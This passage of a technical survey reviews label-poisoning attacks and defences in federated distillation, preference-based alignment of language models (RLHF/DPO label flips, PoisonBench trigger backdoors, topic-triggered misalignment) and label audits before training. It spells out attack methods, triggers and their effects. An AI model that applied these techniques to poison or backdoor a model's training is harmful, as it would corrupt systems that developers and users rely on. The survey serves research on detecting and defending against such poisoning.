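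If the server averages logits instead, a hostile client that sends (0, 0, 19) brings the average to (1.8, 0.9, 1.9), and the third class leads. If it sends (0, 0, 1000), the average is (1.8, 0.9, 100), and softmax gives the third class a probability of almost 1. A client that knows the other nine vectors can produce any average t by sending 10t minus their sum. Applying softmax after averaging yields a valid label but doesn't restore the limit on one client's influence. To restore it, the server has to apply softmax to each client's logits before averaging, or accept only valid probability vectors.

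N counts only the clients that labelled a given image. *FedEMA-Distill* (Reguieg, El Kamili and Sabir, 2026) describes a server that divides the public examples evenly among the participating clients. If these shares don't overlap, only one client labels each image, and a hostile client can move the labels in its share by the full distance of 2.

Clients can also send hard labels. *Little is Enough* (2023) reports 51% accuracy for this approach and 50% for FedMD, in a test that Li and Wang designed for clients with very different data. If the server takes a majority vote, as is done with crowd workers, a hostile minority can change the result only where the honest clients disagree.

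### The logit-poisoning attacks of 2024

The first attacks designed for federated distillation aimed to lower everyone's accuracy. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced FDLA, which gives the top-scoring class the lowest score and gives every other class the next score up. An honest client's output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would become (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). In tests on 50 clients with uneven data, making 30% of the clients hostile lowered average accuracy from 78.7% to 58.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 52.5% to 39.6% on CIFAR-10. Sending only zeros lowered accuracy by about as much.

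These figures probably overstate the harm to honest clients. According to the follow-up paper, FDLA's attackers also trained on their own false outputs, which ruined their own models, and the first paper averaged accuracy over all clients, including the attackers. If 30% of the models guessed at random among ten classes and the others kept their full accuracy, the average would be 58.1% on SVHN and 39.8% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly what the first paper reported.

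A follow-up paper, *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured honest clients separately. It also introduced a stronger attack, which gives the second-ranked class a score of S and every other class −S, where S is any number the attacker chooses. The attackers alter only what they upload and train their own models normally. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy under a basic form of federated distillation. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

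| Dataset | No attack | FDLA, 30% hostile | Peak-controlled, 10% hostile | Peak-controlled, 30% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.5% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 57.8% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 32.1% |

FDLA did no harm in this test. It only rearranges an honest output, so its false scores are no larger than honest ones, whereas the peak-controlled attack can make its scores arbitrarily large. In a separate experiment, accuracy gradually fell by about 20 points as the attackers raised S. If the server had applied softmax to each upload, a very large S could at most have put all of one client's probability on the wrong class.

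An upload containing only the values S and −S is easy to spot. Tang and Zhang's team consider the attack stealthy because the attackers' models looked much like the honest ones, but the server receives outputs rather than models.

*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) describes an attack meant to destroy the information in logits about which classes resemble each other. Reversing the sign of every logit would still leave similar classes with similar scores, so the attack shuffles the scores instead. The attacker trains a classifier on the public data, averages its logits for each class, and sorts the scores into high, middle and low groups. The attacker then searches over random swaps to mix the groups as thoroughly as possible, and finally moves the highest score to where the lowest had been. This produces one shuffling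 table per class. Each hostile client uses these tables to shuffle its logits, then multiplies them by a constant greater than one.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, with up to 30% of clients hostile. At 30%, accuracy fell substantially in FedMD and in DS-FL, a scheme that sharpens the averaged labels, though DS-FL had largely withstood smaller shares of hostile clients. FedDF lost the least accuracy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its use of softmax and to distillation happening on the server. MNIST is an easy dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall on a harder task.

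### Attacks on averaged probabilities

In *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024) first compared distillation, where the server averages clients' probabilities, with federated averaging, where clients upload model parameters. ("Byzantine" clients are those that may behave arbitrarily.) Federated averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise, but distillation lost only a few points of accuracy when 45% of the clients gave each image the same random label.

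The bound on a single label's gradient effect is part of the explanation. If a share α of the clients is hostile, the server's gradient differs from the honest one by at most √2·C·α, where C depends on the model and the public data. Roux and colleagues prove that training on the attacked labels therefore ends near a point where training on the honest labels could also have stopped. How near depends on C, which can be large, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

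They then designed two attacks that do much more damage within the same limit. In the loss maximization attack, each hostile client puts all its probability on the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the class prior attack, it chooses the class least similar to the one the honest clients predict, using similarities computed from a pretrained model. Both attacks assume that the hostile clients see the honest clients' predictions before sending their own.

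With 9 of 20 clients hostile, accuracy on CINIC-10 fell from 80.2% to 76.9% with random labels, to 54.6% with the loss maximization attack and to 45.9% with the class prior attack. In all three cases, the hostile clients put all their probability on the same class for each image, so the attacks differ mainly in the choice of class. Random labels push the model in conflicting directions on similar images, whereas the class prior attack gives all images of ships, for example, the same wrong class, so the effects add up.

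### Defences on the server

A server can replace the mean with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each class separately, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The result may not be a valid label, because its values may not sum to 1. In an example from Roux and colleagues, the median of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1) is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which sums to 0.9. They reject both rules for this reason, whereas Reguieg and colleagues divide the result by its sum. That usually works, but if three clients are each certain of a different class, the median is zero for every class and the division is undefined. Reguieg and colleagues report that the two rules stabilise training when up to 10–20% of the clients are hostile.

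Neither rule removes the influence of clients who collude and keep their answers within the range of honest ones. Suppose 11 honest clients assign the correct class probabilities of 0.50, 0.55, and so on up to 1.00, which average 0.75. Nine colluders can all send 0 or all send 0.50, the lowest honest answer.

| Server's rule | Colluders send 0 | Colluders send 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.413 | 0.638 |
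| Trimmed mean, five values removed at each end | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| Median | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The median gives the same answer in both cases, so hostile clients gain nothing by exaggerating. But when they stay within the honest spread, the plain mean is closer to the truth than the median. The trimmed mean does worst when hostile clients send zeros, because it removes only five of the nine zeros, along with the five highest honest answers. A server that trims has to remove at least as many values at each end as there are hostile clients.

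Roux and colleagues tested this kind of collusion with a method they call Hiding in Plain Sight (HIPS), which limits the attackers to the honest clients' predictions and mixtures of them. The researchers prove that one of the honest predictions is always at least as damaging as any mixture, so all the colluders can copy the most harmful honest prediction for each image.

Roux and colleagues compared several alternatives to the plain mean. The geometric median is the valid label with the smallest total distance to all the predictions. Cronus, an earlier method, finds the direction in which the predictions for an image vary most and discards the predictions furthest out along it until half remain. The reasoning is that colluders who all push the same way increase the variation in that direction. Roux and colleagues' own defence, ExpGuard, also uses each client's record. It scores how far a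 client's predictions stray over all the public images, then multiplies the client's weight by exp(−score) after each round. It can take these scores from any of the other methods, or from the predictions' positions along Cronus's direction without discarding any predictions.

The table gives accuracy on CINIC-10 with 9 of 20 clients hostile and ExpGuard's weights added to every method. Accuracy without an attack was 80.2%.

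| Attack | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | Direction scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 77.1% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Loss maximization | 53.0% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Class prior | 45.8% | 71.9% | 66.1% | 79.2% |
| Loss maximization with HIPS | 75.1% | 67.9% | 67.5% | 73.3% |
| Class prior with HIPS | 72.7% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% |

Hiding made the attacks weaker against the mean and stronger against every other method. A server doesn't know which attack to expect, so the worst result in each column matters most. By that standard, the direction scores are clearly best, with a worst result of 72.9%. Roux and colleagues say ExpGuard improves every method, but on this dataset the other three methods did about as well without it against the first three attacks. The direction scores did less well on CIFAR-100, where the hidden class prior attack reduced accuracy from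 66.8% to 46.4%.

For each class, the server in Yu and colleagues' defense averages each client's logits, groups similar clients and treats the largest group as honest. It then gives more weight to clients whose logits point in the same direction as that group's average. When 30% of clients were hostile, this restored accuracy almost to its level without an attack.

The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are hostile, but the largest group can still be hostile. If 11 honest clients split into groups of six and five, nine colluders sending identical answers form the largest group. Yu and colleagues tested only attackers whose outputs differed clearly from honest ones. Raw logits cause another problem because the softmax weights never reach zero. At a temperature of 1, a client whose logits point in exactly the opposite direction still gets about a seventh of the weight of one in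 full agreement, so it can regain its influence by making its logits about seven times as large. A lower temperature makes this harder.

In *SVAFD* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), clients choose whom to learn from by comparing summaries of each other's average logits for each class. Encryption hides individual logits from the server, which may be hostile. Wen and colleagues report that the system resists eight kinds of poisoning, but they assume that clients submit honest summaries. A client that sent an honest-looking summary and then different logits would violate that assumption.

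All of these defences treat disagreement as a sign of hostility, but honest clients can disagree too. Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, show that clients give unreliable predictions for classes missing from their own data, and that weighting all clients equally then corrupts the averaged labels. Their remedy gives less weight to predictions on unfamiliar examples, but they designed it for honest clients. Roux and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all clients data from the same distribution. In practice, a hospital that sees an unusual disease may look like an outlier on the images where its knowledge is most valuable, and its presence widens the spread of predictions, which makes colluders harder to detect.

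### Backdoors in the averaged label

The results above concern accuracy and provide little evidence about whether hostile clients could plant a backdoor. *Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Knowledge Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2026) presents FD-DBA, which it describes as the first backdoor attack designed specifically for federated distillation. The attacker simulates the distillation step locally to learn how a backdoor passes through it, then uses several optimised triggers to compromise the shared model. The paper reports high attack success and preserved clean accuracy, whether clients have similar or different data and architectures. It also reports that the attack withstands robust aggregation.

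The earlier softFLIP results make it plausible that a minority of hostile clients could steer training through averaged labels. Suppose eight honest clients give every image its true label with certainty and two hostile clients send softFLIP's optimised labels. The mean is then 80% true label and 20% optimised label, a mixture at which softFLIP still succeeded 86.1% of the time. No label moves by more than 0.4, the 2b/N limit for two hostile clients in ten. A median would discard the two hostile labels, but only because the eight honest clients in this example agree perfectly.

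## Preference labels used to align language models

Developers of language models also pool labels from many people, but these labels record which of two answers to a prompt is better. Training a model to favour answers like the preferred ones is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### A comparison is a two-class label

RLHF normally starts with a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of answers a and b into the probability that an annotator prefers a:

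P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

This is the softmax of the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Let t be the probability that the label gives to a, such as the share of annotators who prefer it. The soft label is then (t, 1 − t). Writing s for the difference in rewards, the cross-entropy loss is

−t log σ(s) − (1 − t) log σ(−s) = log(1 + eˢ) − ts

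Its derivative with respect to s is σ(s) − t, which is again the prediction minus the label.

The developer then trains the language model, which this literature calls the policy, to produce answers with high rewards while staying close to a reference model π_ref, usually an earlier version of itself. A weight β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy's KL divergence from π_ref. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

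Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model by solving that relationship for the reward, which gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore uses the loss above with

s = β [log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − log(π(b)/π_ref(b))]

If training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b, the bracketed term is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability that a wins is σ(0.139), or 0.53.

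### The cheapest labels for a chosen reward

Suppose an attacker already has a set of false labels that would produce the reward model they want. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether less label flipping would produce the same model. They first assume the reward model has fixed features. A language model with its last layer removed turns each answer into n numbers, φ(a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(a). Training changes only the weights w.

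Let d_i = φ(a_i) − φ(b_i) be the feature difference in comparison i. The difference in rewards is then w·d_i, and the total loss over N comparisons is

Σ_i log(1 + exp(w·d_i)) − w·Σ_i t_i d_i

The labels appear only in Σ_i t_i d_i, which is a list of n numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum give the same loss for every w, and therefore the same trained model. The attacker can replace the known false labels with whichever set has the same sum and differs least from the honest labels. If t° stands for the honest labels, tᴬ for the known false ones and ζ for the change to make, the problem is

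minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Σ_i ζ_i d_i = Σ_i (tᴬ_i − t°_i) d_i and 0 ≤ t°_i + ζ_i ≤ 1

This is a convex program, which standard software can solve. If the objective is the sum of the absolute changes, we can turn it into a linear program by writing each ζ_i as ζ⁺_i − ζ⁻_i, with both parts non-negative, and minimising the sum of all the parts. A full flip then counts as 1, while the L1 distance between the original and flipped soft labels is 2, because both entries of a two-class label change by 1.

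In an example with one feature, three comparisons have feature differences of 1, 1 and 2, and honest annotators chose the first answer each time. The differences for comparisons where the first answer was chosen sum to 4. Flipping the first two labels reduces this sum to 2, and so does flipping only the third, which takes one flip instead of two. The trained weight is zero in both cases, because a weight of zero predicts ½ for every comparison, and the predicted sum, ½ + ½ + ½ × 2, is also 2. The feature then has no effect on the model's predictions, whereas honest labels would have given it a positive weight.

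A second feature can rule out the smaller label change. If its differences are (1, 1, 0), the attacker has to reproduce two sums, and flipping the third label no longer has the same effect as flipping the first two. With n features and N comparisons, the attacker must satisfy n equations by adjusting N labels, so few features and many comparisons leave more substitutes to choose from. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, for a given target reward, adding features never reduces the minimum label change required.

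They also give a lower bound on that cost. The known change tᴬ − t° affects the sums only through its projection q onto the space spanned by the features, and the cost is at least the sum of q's squared entries divided by its largest absolute entry. In the example with one feature, q is (−⅓, −⅓, −⅔), so the bound is ⅔ divided by ⅔, or 1, which equals the cost of the single flip. Applying q directly would give the valid labels (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) at a cost of 4/3, so the minimum cost can't be higher than that.

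### From probabilities to votes

The program treats t as continuous, but each annotator votes for one answer or the other, so with m annotators per comparison, t can only be a multiple of 1/m. Suppose the attacker in the three-comparison example needs to remove 1 from the sum instead of 2. The smallest continuous change that does this lowers the third probability by 0.5, to ½. With one annotator per comparison, that ½ has to be rounded to 0 or 1, which removes either 2 or nothing. Flipping the first label would remove exactly 1, but rounding the continuous solution doesn't produce that flip.

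Rounding usually does limited damage. If the honest labels are all 0 or 1, the linear program always has an optimal solution with at most n fractional labels, regardless of the number of comparisons. Kusaka and colleagues compared the rounded attack's predictions with the original attack's in tests on random synthetic features. With one annotator per comparison and enough data, the error was about a tenth of the total change the original attack had caused. Savings appeared once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features.

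Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on three language models. They used it to try to reduce the label changes in RLHFPoison, a 2024 attack that flipped 5% of preference labels to make a model's answers longer. They computed the new labels from each model's initial features, then trained the whole model with DPO, so the features could change. The table shows how much longer the answers became than those of a model trained on unaltered labels. PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907 comparisons and HH-RLHF has 160,800.

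| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
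| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving rises with the number of comparisons per feature in every row, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had only 3,820 comparisons, a fifth of which were set aside for testing. It had more features than training examples, and there was no saving.

On HH-RLHF, however, the attack used fewer flips but had a weaker effect. For Phi-3.5-mini, the attacker used 30% fewer flips but lost half of the extra length. Rounding and the changing features could both be responsible. A fairer test would compare the optimised labels with RLHFPoison limited to the same number of flips, since its effect would presumably have weakened too. The results are better evidence that crude label flips can change a fully trained language model than that the optimisation greatly reduces the number of flips needed.

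### Choosing which comparisons to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works with whole label flips from the start. It studies DPO for log-linear policies, where the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(a)). The features ψ(a) are fixed, with length at most 1, and only θ is trained.

Let Δ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Flipping the label adds exactly βΔ to the gradient. The prediction cancels out of the difference between the two gradients, as it does for any change of label under cross-entropy, so with fixed features the shift doesn't depend on θ. If β is 0.1 and Δ is (0.6, −0.8), flipping the label shifts the gradient by (0.06, −0.08) at every step of training.

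Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the parameters θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the honest loss at that point. Training on the flipped labels ends there if the flips cancel this gradient:

Σ v_i over the flipped comparisons = −g†, where v_i = βΔ_i

The loss penalizes distance from the reference parameters, which makes it strongly convex, so it has only one minimum where training can end. The equation to solve is nearly the one Kusaka and colleagues solve, except that each comparison must be either included in the sum or left out. That restriction makes the problem NP-hard in general. Even with a single feature, it is the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

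An approximate match is enough for most purposes. If the flips miss −g† by a distance ε and the loss has curvature of at least c in every direction, the trained parameters are within ε/c of θ†.

### When no set of flips is enough

Two feature vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. If g† has length 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100. An attacker who can tolerate a miss of 2 needs at least 90.

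Since g† is a sum over all the comparisons, it normally grows in proportion to the dataset, and so does this minimum. If a trainer lowers β to defend against flips, only the part of g† that comes from the distance penalty becomes harder to overcome. β also multiplies every comparison's contribution to g†, so for a fixed target its effect largely cancels for those contributions.

The minimum assumes that all the flips push the same way. Yang, Xu and Lai give a tighter condition that takes account of their directions. Let B be the length of the longest v_i, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Expanding the squared length of a sum of K vectors gives K squared lengths and K(K − 1) cross terms, so no K flips can come within ε of the target if

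(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 0.2, μ = 0.25 and an exact target of length 20, this rules out every attack with up to 198 flips, almost twice as many as the simple bound does. Another version uses the spectral norm of the matrix V whose columns are the v_i, which measures how much the vectors can reinforce one another. It rules out K flips if ‖g†‖ − ε is greater than √K times that norm.

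These conditions apply to one target policy at a time, whereas a certificate for a classifier protects a prediction against every allowed change of label. A trainer would have to guess which policy the attacker wants, and an attacker who can't reach that policy might choose another harmful one. The trainer also needs g†, which comes from the honest labels as they were before the attack altered them.

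### Two ways to search for the flips

Yang, Xu and Lai propose two algorithms. The binary-aware lattice attack (BAL-A) first allows each comparison to count any whole number of times, which turns the search into finding the point of a regular grid closest to −g†, a problem that established methods can solve approximately. The algorithm adds a penalty M for each unit used, so that it rarely counts a comparison twice, and finally forces every count to 0 or 1. If M is too small, it doesn't prevent repeated use, and if it is too large, it favors flipping too few labels or none. No single value works for every dataset. The computation also grows quickly with the number of comparisons.

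Binary matching pursuit (BMP-A) chooses flips one at a time, each time picking the comparison whose vector lines up best with what remains of the target and subtracting that vector. It stops when the remainder is small or it reaches the limit on flips. It scores vectors by direction only, so in the example with differences (1, 1, 2) all three comparisons tie, and the algorithm may use two flips when one would be enough. It provably finds a hidden set of K flips if the vectors overlap little enough. For ten flips with vectors of equal length, this guarantee requires the largest cosine between two vectors to be below 1/19.

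The tests of BAL-A and BMP-A used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from DistilBERT, a frozen text model. In each trial, the algorithm received only the sum of the vectors for a randomly chosen set of flips. BAL-A found nearly all of the seven flips among 50 comparisons as long as the penalty was small. With ten flips among 401 comparisons, BMP-A did much better on a subset selected for low overlap (largest cosine 0.26) than on a random subset (largest cosine 0.81). In a matched test with 50 comparisons, both found all seven flips, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds.

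Retraining on those seven flips produced a policy at a distance of 0.224 from the honest one, while the recovered attacks were generally about 0.012 from their targets. However, the distance to the target barely changed in settings where the algorithms picked many wrong flips, so it is weak evidence of whether careful selection mattered.

The trials were also easier than a real attack. An exact solution always existed, and the features had more dimensions (768) than there were comparisons. The vectors are then usually independent, so only one set of flips has the right total, and ordinary least squares would find it. Kusaka and colleagues found the opposite case dangerous, where there are far more comparisons than features.

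### Targeted flips on a larger scale

A follow-up from October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), does cover that regime. It used 6,000 comparisons with 384 features from each of three datasets. The attacker's target was the exact opposite of the honest policy, so the model would penalize everything it should have learned to prefer. Flipping 5% of the labels with BMP-A left 67% to 70% of the required gradient shift missing, and flipping 30% still left 10% to 17% missing. Completely reversing a policy evidently takes many flipped labels, even for an attacker who knows the features and can choose any comparison.

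They also flipped 48,000 of 160,000 Stanford comparisons (30%) in three ways and compared training methods. The table shows the KL divergence between the honest policy and the one trained on the altered labels, so lower is better for the trainer. Noise-robust DPO assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability and corrects the loss for it. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most. The trainer can find them without knowing which labels are false, because a flip reverses v_i but doesn't change its length. The penalty is quadratic in the distance from the reference parameters.

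| Training method | Random flips | Largest shifts flipped | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

With ordinary DPO, the targeted flips moved the policy seven times as far as the same number of random flips. Noise-robust DPO was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against BMP-A. Trim-K works well if the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. BMP-A selects its flips by direction, and only 42% of them were among those comparisons, so Trim-K mostly deleted good data. Most of the protection against BMP-A came from the penalty, but the penalty moved the policy by 0.069 even with no attack, and in the smaller experiments it did more harm than good against attacks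 on 5% of the labels.

### When the features train too

The guarantees above no longer hold when developers update all of a language model's parameters, as they usually do. A flip still shifts the gradient by β times the difference between two vectors, but these vectors are now the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which change as the model trains. Yang, Xu and Lai point out that an attacker can compute them at θ† and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. Training could then stop at θ†, but it may stop somewhere else because the loss is no longer convex. The lower bound on the number of flips also no longer holds, because these vectors can be longer than 1. In RLHF with a separate reward model, even an exact attack on the reward has an uncertain effect on the policy, because that effect depends on the later reinforcement learning.

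Trainable features could also make attacks easier. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case for the trainer, the attacker has to match only one sum instead of n. They consider this too pessimistic in practice, because many different reward models may then fit the altered labels equally well, and the attacker can't control which one the trainer gets.

The evidence for full language models is therefore experimental, and much of it comes from experiments in which the attacker can change more than labels. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 22 models through DPO. In one attack, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of a dataset and appended "What do you think?" to those prompts as a trigger. They favoured pairs of similar overall quality, where a swap is harder to notice. With the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's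 scale. Untriggered answers scored about 63 on that scale in a related test. Honesty fell by at most 12 points. Without the trigger, the models' scores generally stayed within two points of normal. Larger models were no safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average drop over four qualities rose steadily from 16 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 32 billion.

Noise-robust DPO did little to help there either. In a comparison on Llama 2 7B, it reduced the average drop from 30.0 to 28.6 points. IPO, another method, reduced it to 22.7 points but also changed the model's helpfulness on ordinary prompts by 21 points.

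An attacker who can change only labels can't add a trigger phrase to a prompt, but may be able to use something the prompts already contain, as Chen and colleagues did with combinations of objects in photographs. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious training service that searches a customer's data for comparisons on a chosen topic and flips some or all of them, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also uses a topic as the trigger. Its poisoned comparisons, 10% of the training set, teach a model to criticise AI whenever the subject comes up. The attack worked better after DPO on both models tested, while their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. However, this attacker supplies the hostile answers as well as the labels. Someone who can only flip labels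 has to find answers with the desired trait already in the dataset, which is easy for length but may be impossible for an unusual opinion.

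## Checking labels before training

A trainer who gets labels from someone else can audit them before the final training run. When an attack such as FLIP flips hard labels, the only evidence is a label that doesn't fit its image. An audit that looks for such mismatches needs a feature space, which represents each image as a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It also needs a score for how badly each label fits and a rule for using the scores to decide which examples to delete. Dey and Islam varied these choices separately on CIFAR-10 and retrained the classifier on the examples each audit kept.

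### Two scores

Suppose an encoder has turned image i into a feature vector f_i of length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Let ỹ_i be the label that came with the image. The neighbour-disagreement score is the share of the k most similar images that carry a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[ỹ_j ≠ ỹ_i]

N_k(i) is the set of those k images, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an attacker has labelled a truck "deer", and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "truck" and the other two "deer". The truck's score is 0.9, whereas with the correct label it would be 0.1. A simple rule is to delete every image that scores above 0.5, because most of its neighbours have a different label.

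The class-prototype score compares each image with whole classes. The prototype μ_c is the average feature vector of all images labelled c, rescaled to length 1. The score is

p(i) = max_c ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩ − ⟨f_i, μ_{ỹ_i}⟩

This score measures how much better the best-fitting class matches the image than the assigned class does. If the truck image's similarity is 0.8 to the truck prototype, 0.5 to the deer prototype and 0.4 to the cat prototype, it scores 0.3 with the label "deer" and 0 with the label "truck".

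The prototypes are computed using the suspect labels, so flipped labels distort them too. In the dog-to-cat attack, nearly a quarter of the images used to compute the cat prototype were mislabelled, so Dey and Islam also tried trimmed prototypes. They computed each prototype, dropped the 20% of the class farthest from it, and computed it again from the rest.

The prototype score ranks suspicious images more finely than the disagreement score. With 20 neighbours, the disagreement score can take only 21 values, and in the truck-to-deer attack 396 images tied at the maximum of 1. A trainer who wanted to delete only 200 images would have to pick arbitrarily among these. About 92% of images have a prototype score of exactly 0, but the rest, from which the trainer would delete, have roughly 4,000 distinct scores.

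### Filters that search a trained model

With most earlier filters, the trainer first trains a model on the suspect labels and uses one of its later layers as the feature space. The filter then searches within each class for a group of images that stands apart from the others.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Because k-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, the trainer still has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning.

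Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. For each class, their filter subtracts the average feature vector f̄ and finds the direction v in which the features vary most. Image i then gets the score

τ_i = ((f_i − f̄) · v)²

The filter deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the trainer thinks the attacker altered. Tran and colleagues prove that direction v separates the poisoned data from the clean data if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. If ε is 5%, this guarantee requires the averages to be at least about 11σ apart, and the required distance grows as ε shrinks.

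They expect training to create such a gap because a trigger is a strong clue to the label, and the network will amplify it. FLIP provides no such clue, since none of the training images contains the trigger. Any gap then depends on whatever differences remain between a truck mislabelled as a deer and a real deer.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) handles cases where the direction of greatest variance has nothing to do with the poison. Suppose genuine deer features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the mislabelled trucks lie 5 units from the average deer in the second direction. PCA finds the first direction, where the trucks look ordinary. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of the clean data with methods that tolerate some poison, then rescales the features so that clean data has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. After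 rescaling, the trucks are five standard deviations from the average deer.

Its final score combines all directions but gives more weight to those with unusually high variance. For rescaled features h_i with covariance Σ, the score is

τ_i = h_iᵀQh_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

The score weights every direction equally when α = 0 and approaches the PCA score as α grows. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

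Two of the researchers who developed SPECTRE later helped create FLIP. Jha and colleagues tested all three filters against FLIP, and the table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels.

| Trigger | No filter | k-means | PCA | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| Four-corner patch | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Three pixels | 29.9% | 30.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

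The k-means and PCA filters largely failed against the two effective triggers. Their results for the sinusoidal trigger varied widely between runs, which suggests that they removed the backdoor only occasionally. SPECTRE nearly eliminated the attack with every trigger, and with the sinusoidal trigger it also raised clean accuracy from 89.87% to 91.47%. Jha and colleagues recommend that practitioners use SPECTRE even when all the images are clean.

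### Changing only the feature space

These tests don't show whether the weaker filters fail because of their scores or their features. To find out, Dey and Islam kept the scores and labels fixed and changed the features. They took one set from a ResNet-32 trained on the altered labels and another from DINOv2, a public encoder trained on unlabeled web images, which they used without further training. As a control, they also trained a ResNet-32 on clean labels, which a real trainer could not do.

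AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. For dog-to-cat flips, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's and 0.995 on the control's.

When flips are rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the flagged labels are correct. An audit that catches 90% of 1,500 flips and wrongly flags 5% of 48,500 correct labels would delete 1,350 images with flipped labels and 2,425 with correct ones. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is stricter because it depends on the share of flagged labels that are flips. Guessing would score 0.03 here. The table gives AUPRC for the truck-to-deer attack first, then for dog-to-cat.

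| Source of features | Neighbour disagreement | Trimmed prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, altered labels | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, clean labels | 0.97 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The control shows that a classifier's features can be suitable for finding wrong labels. The same network, trained on the same images, gives excellent features for this purpose if the training labels are clean and nearly useless ones if they aren't.

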